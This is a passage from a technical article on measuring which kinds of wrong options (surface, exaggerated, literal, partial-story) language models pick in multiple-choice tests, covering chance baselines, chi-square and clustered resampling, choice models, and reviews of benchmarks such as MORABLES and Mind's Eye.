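The baseline is $E_t/m_t$ for the selection rate and $E_t/W$ for the error share. If every item has one distractor of each of three types, the baseline error share is one third and the baseline selection rate is one third of the model's error rate. The 25% selection rate expected from blind guessing among four options is the wrong baseline, because a model that knows most of the answers will pick every type of distractor less often than that.

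The baseline matters most when questions have more distractors of one type than another. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of social reasoning, has questions with one distractor written by an expert and two written by a language model. The model-written distractors drew 77.9% of errors and the expert-written ones drew 22.1%, a ratio of more than three to one. But the model-written pair would draw 66.7% of errors if models picked wrong options at random. Per option, the model-written distractors drew about 39% of errors and the expert-written ones about 22%, a ratio of less than two to one.

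Here is an invented test in which the two measures disagree. It has 200 items with three distractors each. In 180 items, two distractors are surface and one is exaggerated. In the other 20, there is one surface, one exaggerated and one abstract distractor. The model gets 64 of the 180 items wrong and 12 of the 20, with chance baselines in brackets:

| Type | Offered | Picked | Selection rate | Error share |
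|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 380 | 38 | 10% (12%) | 50% (61%) |
| Exaggerated | 200 | 30 | 15% (13%) | 39% (33%) |
| Abstract | 20 | 8 | 40% (20%) | 11% (5%) |

Abstract options have the highest selection rate, but their error share is the lowest only because the test rarely offered them. The same thing happened in *EpiQAL* (2026), a test on epidemiology papers. The distractor type with the highest selection rate, which *EpiQAL* calls the "deception rate", had only 8 examples among 1,787 distractors.

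The selection rate also needs careful interpretation. The baseline rate for abstract options is 20%, well above the rates for other options, because the model did worse on the 20 items that contained them. The counts don't show whether the abstract options made those items harder or something else did.

This problem goes away if all $N$ items have one distractor of each type. Then $m_t = N$ for every type, and the selection rate is the error share multiplied by the model's error rate, $W/N$. The two measures therefore rank the types in the same order for a given model.

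Error share and selection rate can rank two models differently. Suppose that on a 100-item test, one model makes 10 errors, 5 of them exaggerated options, and another makes 40 errors, 12 of them exaggerated options. The first model has the higher error share (50% against 30%) but the lower selection rate (5% against 12%). Estimating how often a model will overstate a finding requires the selection rate, while the error share is more useful for studying the kinds of errors it makes.

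### A worked example with 200 errors

Suppose a model errs on 200 separate items, each with one abstract, one exaggerated and one surface distractor. It picks the abstract option 90 times, the exaggerated one 60 times and the surface one 50 times. If it had no preference, the expected count would be 66.7 for each type. The chi-square test measures how far the counts are from that:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_t \frac{(n_t - E_t)^2}{E_t} = 8.17 + 0.67 + 4.17 \approx 13.0$$

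The three counts must add up to 200, so only two can vary freely, and the test has 2 degrees of freedom. The p-value is then $e^{-\chi^2/2} = e^{-6.5}$, or about 0.0015. A model with no preference would produce counts at least this uneven in about 3 tests out of 2,000.

Most of the 13.0 comes from the abstract options, which account for 45% of the errors (95% confidence interval 38% to 52%). The gap between 60 exaggerated and 50 surface choices could easily be chance (p = 0.34). So the data support the claim that abstract options drew more than their share of errors, but not a full ranking of the three types. They also don't show that abstraction was the cause. If the abstract options were also the shortest, the model might have been choosing by length.

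The test assumes that the 200 errors are independent, meaning that knowing about one error does not help predict another. One model answering 200 unrelated items comes close to meeting this assumption but can still violate it. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether a model gets groups of questions right or wrong together. Ali found no detectable pattern when the answers were drawn independently, but did find one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

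Running the same items again shows how stable a model's choices are, but it doesn't add independent errors either. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), a model called Jev answered the same questions eight times. It got 1,079 of them wrong at least once and chose 1,676 different wrong options across those questions, so it often moved from one distractor to another. A tester with eight runs should average the choices within each item and treat the item as one observation.

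### Several models answering the same items

A tester with only 20 items might collect 200 errors by giving the items to ten models. Suppose all ten models get every item wrong and always agree on the wrong option, which is abstract in 9 items, exaggerated in 6 and surface in 5. The pooled counts are again 90, 60 and 50, and chi-square is again 13.0. But the tester has seen only 20 choices, each counted ten times. For counts of 9, 6 and 5, chi-square is 1.3 and p is 0.52.

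Real models agree less than this, but still much more than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more, so the problem is unlikely to go away as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models that failed a question chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average.

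These measures also need the right baseline. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) compares the share of wrong answers that fall on an item's most-chosen distractor with 0.33. That baseline is too low when few models err. If two models err and each picks one of the three distractors at random, the share already averages 0.67.

A rough correction shows how much the agreement costs. Let $\rho$ be the agreement beyond chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for complete agreement. For Kim and colleagues' figure, $\rho = (0.60 - 0.33)/(1 - 0.33) = 0.4$. If $k$ models err on each item, the number of pooled errors should be divided by the *design effect*:

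$$1 + (k - 1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.4 = 4.6$$

So 200 errors from ten models on 20 items would carry about as much information as 43 independent errors. Chi-square falls from 13.0 to about 2.8, and p rises to about 0.24.

A better method is to estimate the uncertainty from the data by resampling whole items:

1. Put all the models' answers to an item in one bundle.
2. Draw bundles at random, with replacement, until there are as many as the test has items.
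3. Calculate the error share of each type in this new sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the interval for abstract options excludes the baseline, the models picked them more or less often than chance. Because resampling keeps each bundle whole, ten models making the same mistake count as one event. If several items share a passage, the bundle should include all the items on that passage. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, has a function that resamples this way.

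Resampling can be less accurate than adjusted standard errors when several questions are about the same passage, according to simulations cited in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes one such adjustment, the *clustered standard error*, as a sliding scale. At one end, the answers in a group always agree and the whole group counts as one observation. At the other end, the answers are unrelated and each counts separately.

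The other option is a mixed-effects regression. Let $P_{im}$ be the probability that model $m$, having got item $i$ wrong, picked the abstract option out of three distractors:

$$\log\frac{P_{im}}{1 - P_{im}} = \log\frac{1/3}{2/3} + \beta_m + b_i$$

The term $\beta_m$ is model $m$'s own tendency to pick abstract options, and zero means no tendency. The term $b_i$ accounts for differences between items, since some abstract options attract every model because of their phrasing. Without $b_i$, the regression would count one such option as repeated evidence of a general preference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar statistical model for test scores. When questions come in groups, it includes one term for the group and another for the question within it, and warns against leaving out the question term.

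Either method supports conclusions about how these models would do on new items of the same kind, but ten models, several perhaps from the same company, are a poor basis for conclusions about language models in general.

### A model of the choice

Counting by type can't separate properties that tend to occur together. Exaggerated options may also be longer, for example. A *choice model* estimates the effect of each property while holding the others fixed. It gives each option a score $u$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

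$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad u_i = \beta_C C_i + \beta_G G_i + \beta_S S_i + \beta_L L_i$$

The sum in the denominator covers all the item's options, including the correct one. $C$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. $G$ is the number of steps by which an option is more general than the correct answer, and $S$ is the number of steps by which it is stronger, as on the scales for the clinic item. $L$ is the option's length in words. Adding one unit of a property to an option multiplies its odds against any other option by $e^{\beta}$.

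| Coefficient | Meaning if positive |
|---|---|
| $\beta_C$ | The model favours the correct answer over a wrong one that is equally general, strong and long. |
| $\beta_G$ | Among options that are otherwise alike, the model favours the more general one. |
| $\beta_S$ | Among options that are otherwise alike, the model favours the stronger claim. |
| $\beta_L$ | The model favours longer options whatever they claim. |

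A negative coefficient means the model avoids the property. $G$ should count only sweeping steps or only vaguer steps, so a test with both kinds needs two coefficients.

Suppose the coefficients are 2.0 for correctness, 0.4 for generality, 0.2 for strength and 0.05 for length. For four options from the clinic item, the model predicts:

| Option | $C$ | $G$ | $S$ | $L$ | $u$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
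| Missed appointments fell at the two clinics. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2.35 | 58% |
| Missed appointments fall at every clinic that sends reminders. | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1.25 | 19% |
| Missed appointments fell by at least half at the two clinics. | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 0.95 | 14% |
| Missed payments fell at the two clinics. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.35 | 8% |

The model is about 2.5 times as likely to pick the sweeping option as the surface one. The sweeping option's generality accounts for a factor of 2.2, and its two extra words for a factor of 1.1. The exaggerated option's four extra words add 0.2 to its score, half as much as its two steps of exaggeration, which add 0.4.

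Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, used a model of this form to study how AI agents choose between software tools. All the tools in each comparison could do the job. Their descriptions differed in one detail, and the study rotated their order in the list. When a tool for sending email called the address field "recipient_id" instead of "to", five models chose it only 1–10% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because no choice was wrong, these figures measure preference alone. Choices of distractors don't, because a model may pick a sweeping option either because it favors broad claims or because it fails to detect that the claim is unsupported. To separate these two explanations, a test also needs items in which the broad option is correct.

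Li and colleagues' results also show how the estimates can fail. In one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus chose the same version of a tool in every trial. No finite coefficient fits such data best, because a larger one always fits better. The same would happen with a strong model that never picks a surface distractor, and the tester should then report the counts. In some other comparisons, Qwen3.7-Plus chose only by position, so its choices gave no information about the effect of the descriptions. A choice model for test items should therefore include a term for position, or the tester should rotate the options.

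The effect of length may be less simple than the formula assumes. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) found that scores rose when the correct option became longer and fell when one wrong option became longer, as a positive $\beta_L$ would predict. But when all the wrong options became longer, models tended to choose the correct one, the opposite of that prediction. Perhaps models tend to pick the option whose length differs from the rest. One way to check this would be to add a term for the difference between an option's length and the average length of the others.

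The formula also implies that adding an option never changes how often the model picks one existing option relative to another. This is doubtful when options are near-copies. Two almost identical exaggerated options would probably split the choices that one would get alone, but the formula predicts that together they would get nearly twice as many.

In 1972, the psychologist R. Darrell Bock proposed a related model that gives each option its own coefficients instead of describing it by its properties. For a test-taker of ability $\theta$, the score of option $k$ is $u_k = a_k\theta + c_k$, where $c_k$ is the option's basic appeal and $a_k$ is how its appeal changes with ability. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) points out that this is multinomial logistic regression, which most statistical software can fit once ability is known.

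*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended Bock's model and applied it to 189 language models and 31,554 questions. The extension added terms for each model's preference for certain answer positions, for how sharply it concentrates its probability on one option, and for guessing on questions that are too hard for it. Knowing which wrong option a model favoured, rather than only that it was wrong, doubled the information that a question gave about the model's ability. Ranking the models by their wrong answers alone gave nearly the same order as using the full data (a rank correlation of 0.94).

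A distractor's appeal depends on which model is answering. An option that reflects partial knowledge may attract middling models but not weak or strong ones, so a $\beta_G$ estimated from small models may not hold for large ones. Bock's model can show which distractors are chosen often at each level of ability, but explaining why requires coefficients for properties such as generality and strength.

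### An analysis that found no preference

Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) ran most of these tests in *Mind's Eye* to find out whether a model that gets a visual puzzle wrong favours the option that looks most like the correct answer. They studied two tasks with four options each. In Mental Transformation, the model sees a shape made of blocks and picks the picture that shows it rotated. In Paper Folding, the model sees a sheet being folded and punched, and picks where the holes will be when it is unfolded. In each item, they designated one distractor as the close lookalike. The study therefore covers visual similarity but not abstract or exaggerated wording.

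If models had no preference, a third of their errors would fall on the lookalike and the rest on the other two distractors. A chi-square test on the pooled errors found no significant difference from this split for Mental Transformation ($\chi^2 = 0.59$, p = 0.44) or Paper Folding ($\chi^2 = 0.42$, p = 0.52). Pooling models normally makes a chi-square too large, so it can't explain these small values.

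An average can hide a strong preference among the wrong options on individual items, so Sinha and colleagues also ran an exact binomial test on each item. Before correction for multiple comparisons, 5 of 50 Paper Folding items and 3 of 25 Mental Transformation items were significant at the 0.05 level. Chance alone would produce, on average, up to about 2.5 and 1.25 significant items, respectively.

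They then applied the Holm correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. With 50 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/50, or 0.001, the next below 0.05/49, and so on until one fails. No item in either task passed.

However, an item could hardly have passed. If $n$ models get an item wrong and all choose the lookalike, the p-value is $(1/3)^n$, which is below 0.001 only when $n$ is at least seven. The paper's breakdown of choices covers seven models. If the item tests used the same seven, a Paper Folding item could pass only if every model chose the lookalike.

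The third analysis was a regression that allowed for several answers to the same item. Sinha and colleagues call it mixed-effects, but the method they describe is a generalised estimating equation, which estimates the average share across items and adjusts its standard error for clustering, without a separate term for each item. The coefficients below measure the difference from one third on the log-odds scale, and the last two columns convert them into error shares:

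| Task | Coefficient | Standard error | p | Share on the lookalike | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Transformation | 0.156 | 0.266 | 0.56 | 37% | 26–50% |
| Paper Folding | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.61 | 35% | 28–43% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply confused by similar-looking options, but the models may have been too poor at the task for the similarity to affect their choices. The seven models in the breakdown got 20–36% of the Mental Transformation items right and 15–31% of the Paper Folding items, when guessing would give 25%. A model that is guessing will spread its errors evenly however good the distractors are.

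The human results fit this reading. Thirty people answered five questions from each task and got about 80% right, which leaves roughly 30 errors per task. Chi-square was 3.21 for Mental Transformation (p = 0.073) and 6.12 for Paper Folding (p = 0.014). Sinha and colleagues describe a trend towards the lookalike, but the Paper Folding result is significant, even after a Holm correction for two tests. With about 30 errors per task, these values imply that people chose the lookalike in around half of their mistakes.

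The participants' errors are no more independent than those of several models, because all their questions came from a pool of 20 per task and several people saw each one. A significant result for people and a non-significant one for models do not prove that the two groups differ, and the study does not report a direct test of the difference.

### What a null result can show

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no preference, and they may be equally compatible with a strong one. In the 200-error example, 45% of errors fell on abstract options. The interval for Mental Transformation extends to 50%, so a preference as strong as 45% could have gone undetected there. The Paper Folding interval ends at 43%, which narrowly rules out a preference that strong.

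The number of independent errors determines how small a preference a test can detect. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of a significant result when the baseline is one third:

| True error share | Independent errors needed | Items needed if the model is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 400 |
| 45% | 130 | 1,300 |
| 40% | 400 | 4,000 |
| 36% | 2,500 | 25,000 |

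The standard errors in the regression are about as large as you would get from 60 independent wrong answers for Mental Transformation and 150 for Paper Folding. Sixty is far too few to reliably detect a share of 45%, while 150 is just enough.

Accurate models make few errors, so it is harder to measure which wrong options they prefer. More tempting distractors would help. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) mentions a rule of thumb from human testing that each distractor should attract about 5% of test-takers, except on very easy questions. But the tester has to test the distractors on models, because one that tempts people may not tempt a model. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes a distractor that was very successful with people but received almost no probability from a small Qwen model. If option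 probabilities are available, the tester can also use the distractors' probabilities on items the model answers correctly, so every item gives some information.

To make a null result useful, the tester should decide before the test how large a preference must be to matter. If the limit is an error share of 40%, an interval from 30% to 38% is good evidence that any preference is too small to matter. Neither of the *Mind's Eye* intervals meets that standard.

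## Which attract more errors, surface or deep distractors

In Sinha and colleagues' visual puzzles, models showed no sign of favouring the closest wrong option. In text-based tests, errors do concentrate on one type of wrong option, but which type depends on the question. Models mostly choose options that fit part of the story when they get the moral of a fable wrong, and the literal reading when they miss a speaker's hint. In most of these tests, they rarely choose options that only share words with the text.

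### Wrong morals for fables

*MORABLES* contains 709 short fables, many of them Aesop's, each with its published moral and four distractors. In one, a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to whoever removes it. A crane reaches in, pulls out the bone and asks for the reward. The wolf replies that she should be content to have got her head out of his mouth. The correct moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

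Two of the distractors come from other fables, and GPT-4o wrote the other two:

| Distractor | Source of the moral | Link to the fable |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-character | Another fable | Similar characters |
| Trait-injected | Another fable, with adjectives added | Words that describe this fable's characters |
| Feature-based | GPT-4o | The characters' traits |
| Partial-story | GPT-4o | The first 10% of the sentences |

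The average fable has fewer than six sentences, so the partial-story moral is based on little more than the opening. "Desperation can turn foes into allies" appears to be one of these morals. It fits a wolf begging other animals for help, but not the story's ending.

Two readers chose the best moral for each fable, and the researchers replaced a moral or a distractor in 152 fables where this revealed a problem. They then tested eleven models. The table shows how often each model chose each option. The error shares in brackets exclude answers in an invalid format.

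| Model | Correct | Similar-character | Trait-injected | Feature-based | Partial-story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.4% | 4.0% (6%) | 8.0% (13%) | 20.4% (33%) | 29.3% (47%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 12.9% (20%) | 13.2% (20%) | 18.1% (27%) | 21.7% (33%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.8% | 2.6% (5%) | 6.3% (12%) | 16.8% (32%) | 27.5% (52%) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56.9% | 3.3% (9%) | 4.0% (11%) | 11.5% (33%) | 16.2% (46%) |
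| o3-mini | 66.3% | 2.7% (8%) | 3.7% (11%) | 10.4% (31%) | 16.8% (50%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.6% | 2.5% (9%) | 2.1% (7%) | 10.0% (34%) | 14.6% (50%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.6% | 2.1% (8%) | 1.5% (6%) | 8.8% (35%) | 13.1% (51%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 2.3% (11%) | 2.1% (10%) | 5.6% (27%) | 10.4% (51%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 1.5% (8%) | 2.8% (15%) | 6.8% (35%) | 8.2% (42%) |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 1.6% (10%) | 1.3% (8%) | 4.9% (31%) | 8.1% (51%) |
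| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 2.6% (17%) | 2.2% (14%) | 3.7% (24%) | 6.8% (44%) |

Every fable has one distractor of each type, so random errors would fall on each type 25% of the time. The partial-story moral accounted for between 33% and 52% of errors in all eleven models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made only about 108 errors per run, so its 44% share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 54%, still well above chance.

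All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. Newer models took some of the tests described below, but not this one.

### Do weak models fall for surface cues?

The error shares give little support to the paper's conclusion that larger models misread the theme of a story while smaller ones follow superficial cues. Of the small models, only Llama 3.1 8B fits that pattern, with 40% of its errors on the two morals borrowed from other fables. Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B made 17% and 19% of their errors on those morals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model, made 31%, the second-highest share in the table, and it chose the similar-character moral exactly as often as Qwen 2.5 7B did.

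The table is also a doubtful comparison of surface and deep options. GPT-4o wrote both of the most popular distractors, and both of the unpopular ones are adapted from existing morals, so either the writer or the depth could explain the difference. The added adjectives sometimes leave an option making little sense. One option for the wolf and the crane says that "ungrateful dissension is a brave and slavish thing", which a model could reject without reading the fable. The models have probably also seen many of these fables with their morals during training, so they may recognise a borrowed moral as belonging to a different story, which they could not do with a newly written one.

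The similar-character moral is also an odd surface distractor because morals seldom mention the characters. The option about the value of liberty, for example, mentions neither a wolf nor a crane. Such a distractor would mainly mislead a model that had learned to associate certain animals with certain morals.

The feature-based moral is also hard to classify as surface or deep. GPT-4o wrote it from a list of adjectives, without seeing any of the plot, so it can't be a reading of the story that fails on one point. It is a sensible saying on a related theme. Of the four, only the partial-story moral can reasonably be called a deep distractor.

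GPT-4o wrote both the partial-story and the feature-based morals, so comparing them avoids the problem of different authorship. All eleven models chose the partial-story moral more often, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9. This is better evidence that deep distractors attract more errors than the comparison with the borrowed morals is. Some of the difference may still come from partial-story morals that were nearly correct. An automatic check flagged about 25% of the partial-story morals and 15% of the feature-based ones as suspiciously similar to the true moral, and the researchers reviewed the flagged morals by hand.

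The researchers also tried two simpler kinds of wrong option but dropped them because models almost never chose them. One was a sentence copied from the fable. This is an almost purely surface distractor, but a model can rule it out by its form because it isn't a moral. The other was the opposite of the true moral in nearly the same words, such as "Appearances are truthful" for "Appearances are deceptive."

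Opposites have a different weakness, which is that models can usually reject them without reading the fable. When models had to choose between a moral and its opposite, they were right 93–98% of the time. The models that the researchers retested without the fable were still right 90–94% of the time, presumably because the opposite of good advice is usually bad advice. The low error rate with opposites is therefore weak evidence about whether similar wording can mislead a model when both options are plausible.

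### Taking away the list, or the answer

A model that chooses a wrong moral from a list might still reject it when judging it alone. In a second version of the test, models judged each moral separately as true or false, for a total of 3,545 statements, a fifth of them true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 92% of the correct morals, and its published precision implies that it also accepted about 20% of the distractors, or nearly one per fable. Mistral 7B accepted 97% of the correct morals and about 84% of the distractors. So even a strong model accepted many distractors, and it did well on the original test because it could compare them with a better moral.

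A third version replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options". GPT-4o did best but chose this only 30.1% of the time, compared with 17.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1% for Mixtral. In the true/false version, GPT-4o had rejected about 21% of the morals it picked here, Claude 38% and DeepSeek V3 49%.

The researchers suggest two reasons, that the distractors are sensible morals in themselves and that models tend to agree with whatever a user proposes. In either case, models choose some wrong answers only because they rank the other options lower. An error share measures which wrong option a model ranks highest, though the model may not rate any of them as correct.

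The researchers also planted a surface cue by adding an empty sentence such as "It is what it is" to the fable, with a matching moral, "Accept things as they are", among the options. When the sentence came at the end, GPT-4o chose its moral 4.9% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 9.5%, and their accuracy fell by about four and five percentage points, respectively. When it came at the beginning, both models chose its moral less often (2.8% and 2.2%), and Llama's accuracy did not change.

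GPT-4o chose the feature-based moral in the original test as often as it chose the moral of the closing sentence, and Llama chose it slightly less often. A cue unrelated to the plot can therefore attract about as many errors as a plausible theme, at least if it is the last thing the model reads. However, "Accept things as they are" is a fair interpretation of one sentence in the text, so the option shares more with the text than vocabulary.

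### Taking a hint literally

The tests of implied meaning give a different result. Their design goes back to *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, which used items that psychologists had written for people. In one, a man called Nate is heading for the door when his wife gestures towards a bulging garbage bag and asks whether he is going out. The options for what she means are:

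- **Correct answer:** She wants Nate to take the garbage out.
- **Literal distractor:** She wants to know Nate's plans.
- **Loose association:** She wants Nate to bring his friends over.
- **Shared words:** She wants Nate to spend more time with the family.

The study tested seven models, from GPT-2 up to text-davinci-002, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-2 and another very small model spread their choices about evenly. Two somewhat better models preferred the literal option to the correct one. The three best usually gave the most weight to the correct answer and the second most to the literal one.

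A literal option still has to be believable to attract errors. One item describes investors as "squirrels collecting nuts". The fully literal option was that the company had hired squirrels, but the better models preferred the option that the investors enjoy picking nuts as much as squirrels do.

*VakyArth* has items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and native speakers wrote the distractors to include literal readings. In a Punjabi example, someone arrives late and their aunt remarks that the VIP has come, so the programme can begin. All five models took this as a warm welcome. Overall, 59.1% of the models' errors fell on the literal distractor, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. This figure covers only the items where the researchers could clearly identify one option as literal, and it pools all the models, which may have made many of the same mistakes.

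The same test has a version without a list of interpretations. The model is given a remark and a statement, and must classify the statement as following from the remark, contradicting it, or neither. For example, a teacher tells a pupil that he has conquered a fort by passing an exam, and the statement might be that he won a real fort. When the right answer was "contradicts", models chose "follows" 53.8% of the time and "contradicts" only 23.1%. They also chose "follows" in 78.8% of the cases where it was right, so some of the errors may come from a general tendency to choose "follows". Even so, the result suggests that the literal bias does not depend on having a literal option to pick.

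The most recent results come from Cao and colleagues, who tested eight models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Part of their test reuses items from the collection that supplied the Nate question, along with Chinese adaptations, so it shows whether the older finding holds for newer models but isn't independent evidence from new items. The models chose literal options in 79% of their errors in English and 66% in Chinese, compared with the roughly one third expected from random choice among the wrong options.

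The literal share did not fall as models got better. On the English items it was 69% for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model, and 86% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash made only six errors, all of them literal. Those six may come from as few as two questions, because each question appeared in three wordings.

### Are models more literal than people?

To compare models with people, Cao and colleagues wrote harder items from scenes in an American and a Chinese television comedy. Ten native speakers of each language answered 60 items. The table gives the share of errors that were literal. "Evasion" means replies that break the normal rules of conversation, such as praising the coffee in response to an awkward question.

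| Items | Models | People | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 38% | 21% | 68 |
| English irony | 54% | 45% | 29 |
| English evasion | 65% | 60% | 42 |
| Chinese humour | 30% | 12% | 67 |
| Chinese irony | 76% | 15% | 20 |
| Chinese evasion | 36% | 17% | 18 |

In every row, literal choices made up a larger share of models' errors than of humans' errors, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap is by far the largest for Chinese irony, where the human figure is based on only twenty errors, three of them literal. The gaps for English irony and evasion are small enough to be due to chance.

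People and models also got different questions wrong. The models answered about half of these questions correctly, while people answered 77% correctly in English and 83% in Chinese. Human errors therefore come mostly from the hardest questions, where the literal reading may be less tempting for both people and models. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both got wrong.

The strongest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was much closer to people. Literal options accounted for 47% of its errors on the English scenes and 17% on the Chinese ones, compared with averages of 42% and 15% for people. Its accuracy was also at or above the human level on nearly all of these items. However, it made only 24 errors in English and 18 in Chinese, and 66% of the Chinese errors made by the next best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were still literal. The excess of literal errors may shrink in the best models,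 but there is too little data to be sure.

The instructions also made some difference. When Cao and colleagues first asked a model what the speaker was thinking or intending, the literal option's share of errors on the shorter English items fell from 79% to 73%, and accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Asking for general step-by-step reasoning raised that share slightly, to 80%. With the question about the speaker, some errors moved to other wrong options, so steering a model away from the literal meaning did not always lead it to the intended one.

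Cao and colleagues suggest that models choose literal options because their meaning overlaps so much with that of the remark. Overlap in wording alone would not explain the results, because several other distractors also repeat words from the scene, and the group containing most of them drew only 7% of errors on the shorter English items. That group's share rose to 26% on the harder television scenes, so loose associations may matter more when a model struggles to follow the scene. Those scenes also cover fewer kinds of question, which could explain some of the rise.

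### Near-misses in research papers

*EpiQAL* tests how well models understand papers about the spread of disease. In its simplest set of questions, the source paper states the answer directly. One question asks which outcome the World Health Organization recommends for judging how well drugs work against intestinal worms. The answer is the egg reduction rate, and one distractor is the cure rate.

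GPT-5-mini sorted the distractors into types, and the researchers checked a small sample by hand. In this set, models chose near-misses in meaning 16.8% of the time, but chose options with the wrong measure, context or entity only 8.0–9.4% of the time. The latter options often name something that appears in the paper, which makes them closer to surface distractors. This is fairly direct evidence that deep distractors mislead models more when the task is to find a fact.

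It has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5-mini labeled options that already existed, and since a near-miss is by definition close to the answer, the near-miss label may have gone to whichever options were hardest to rule out. Second, models could select more than one option, so some of the choices may come from a model that selected the right answer and added a near-miss as a hedge.

A second set requires several steps of reasoning, and every distractor in it contains a reasoning error, such as reversing cause and effect. No type of distractor seems to stand out when all the wrong options are deep, as selection rates ranged only from 15.9% to 19.2%. These rates are roughly the same as for near-misses in the simpler set, but the two sets are not strictly comparable because the researchers deliberately made the second one harder and gave it more options per question.

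In a third set, which hides each paper's discussion section, options based on speculation or the study's limitations had the highest reliable rate, 21.0%.

### Proverbs in three languages

Haj Ahmed and Grissom give models a short scene and ask which proverb fits it. In a Japanese example, a maths teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out. The options are:

| Option | Type |
|---|---|
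| Tap the stone bridge before crossing. | Correct answer |
| An inch ahead is darkness. | Same theme |
| Experience is worth more than a tortoise's shell. | Different theme, but the closest embedding |
| Ten people, ten colours. | Random |

They describe the third option as a trap for models that rely on surface similarity. This is debatable because embeddings also capture meaning, and a proverb about experience is fairly close in meaning to one about caution.

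Fourteen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, made these errors:

| Type | Arabic | Amharic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest embedding | 34.4% | 32.9% | 34.2% |
| Same theme | 31.2% | 34.7% | 35.8% |
| Random | 26.9% | 32.4% | 30.1% |

The Arabic figures add up to only 92.5%, so some wrong answers are missing from the breakdown. In Arabic and Japanese, the random proverb drew the fewest errors, as intended. The other two types are too close to rank, and their order changes between languages. The Japanese test has only 100 items, and the gap between those two types in Japanese is about seven of 441 errors.

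The results differed between models. A wrong option can only attract a model that understands enough of the text to find it plausible. For Gemma 3 27B in Arabic, the share of errors on the closest-embedding proverb was 16.2 percentage points higher than the share on the random one. For the smallest Gemma, with 270 million parameters, errors were spread evenly across the types. That model picked the fourth option about 90% of the time, so it could hardly have been responding to the proverbs. Errors were also spread evenly in Amharic, where the best model scored 41.3% against 25% for guessing.

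### Partly correct answers about Persian culture

*PERCUL* (Moosavi Monazzah, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses short stories that hint at a Persian custom without naming it. In one, Maryam comes home with the best exam result in her class. Her mother fetches a small container, fragrant smoke fills the room, and she walks around Maryam reciting a prayer. The correct answer is that the mother burned espand, the seeds of wild rue.

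The researchers generated candidate distractors for each story using six rules:

| Rule | Option |
|---|---|
| Partly correct | Mother lit an incense stick. |
| Misinterpretation | Mother cooked food. |
| Unrelated fact | Mother hugged her. |
| Plausible but unsupported | Mother held a prayer ceremony. |
| Wrong noun | Maryam burned espand. |
| Overgeneralisation | Mother always burns espand. |

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 81.7% of the 592 questions correctly, compared with 93% for people. Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues analyzed the errors and concluded that models often rely on surface details instead of combining the clues in a story.

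That is evidence about how the models read, not about which type of distractor they choose. A model could read superficially and still choose deep distractors. For example, a model that relies only on the smoke and the smell might well choose the incense stick, which is a deep distractor because it matches most of the scene but not the prayer or the circling. The hug is closer to a surface distractor, since the story mentions it but it has nothing to do with the custom.

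Counting models' choices by rule would also need care, because the six kinds of distractor do not appear equally often in the test. Annotators picked three per story from the candidates, favouring those that suited the story best. Showing that partly correct options mislead models most would therefore require measuring how often models choose each kind when it is available, not just its share of all errors.

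### How the results could fit together

In these tests, part of the evidence supports each of the popular wrong options. The partial-story moral fits the opening of the fable. "She wants to know Nate's plans" is what the question would mean if there were no bag of garbage. The moral of the planted sentence fits that sentence. By contrast, a moral with a few of the characters' adjectives inserted doesn't fit any part of the story especially well, and neither does the idea that Nate's wife wants him to spend more time with the family.

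If this is right, a distractor's closeness to the correct answer matters less than how much of the evidence a model must overlook for the distractor to seem correct. None of these studies was designed to test this idea. A test would need to measure how well the evidence supports each option, independently of which options models choose.

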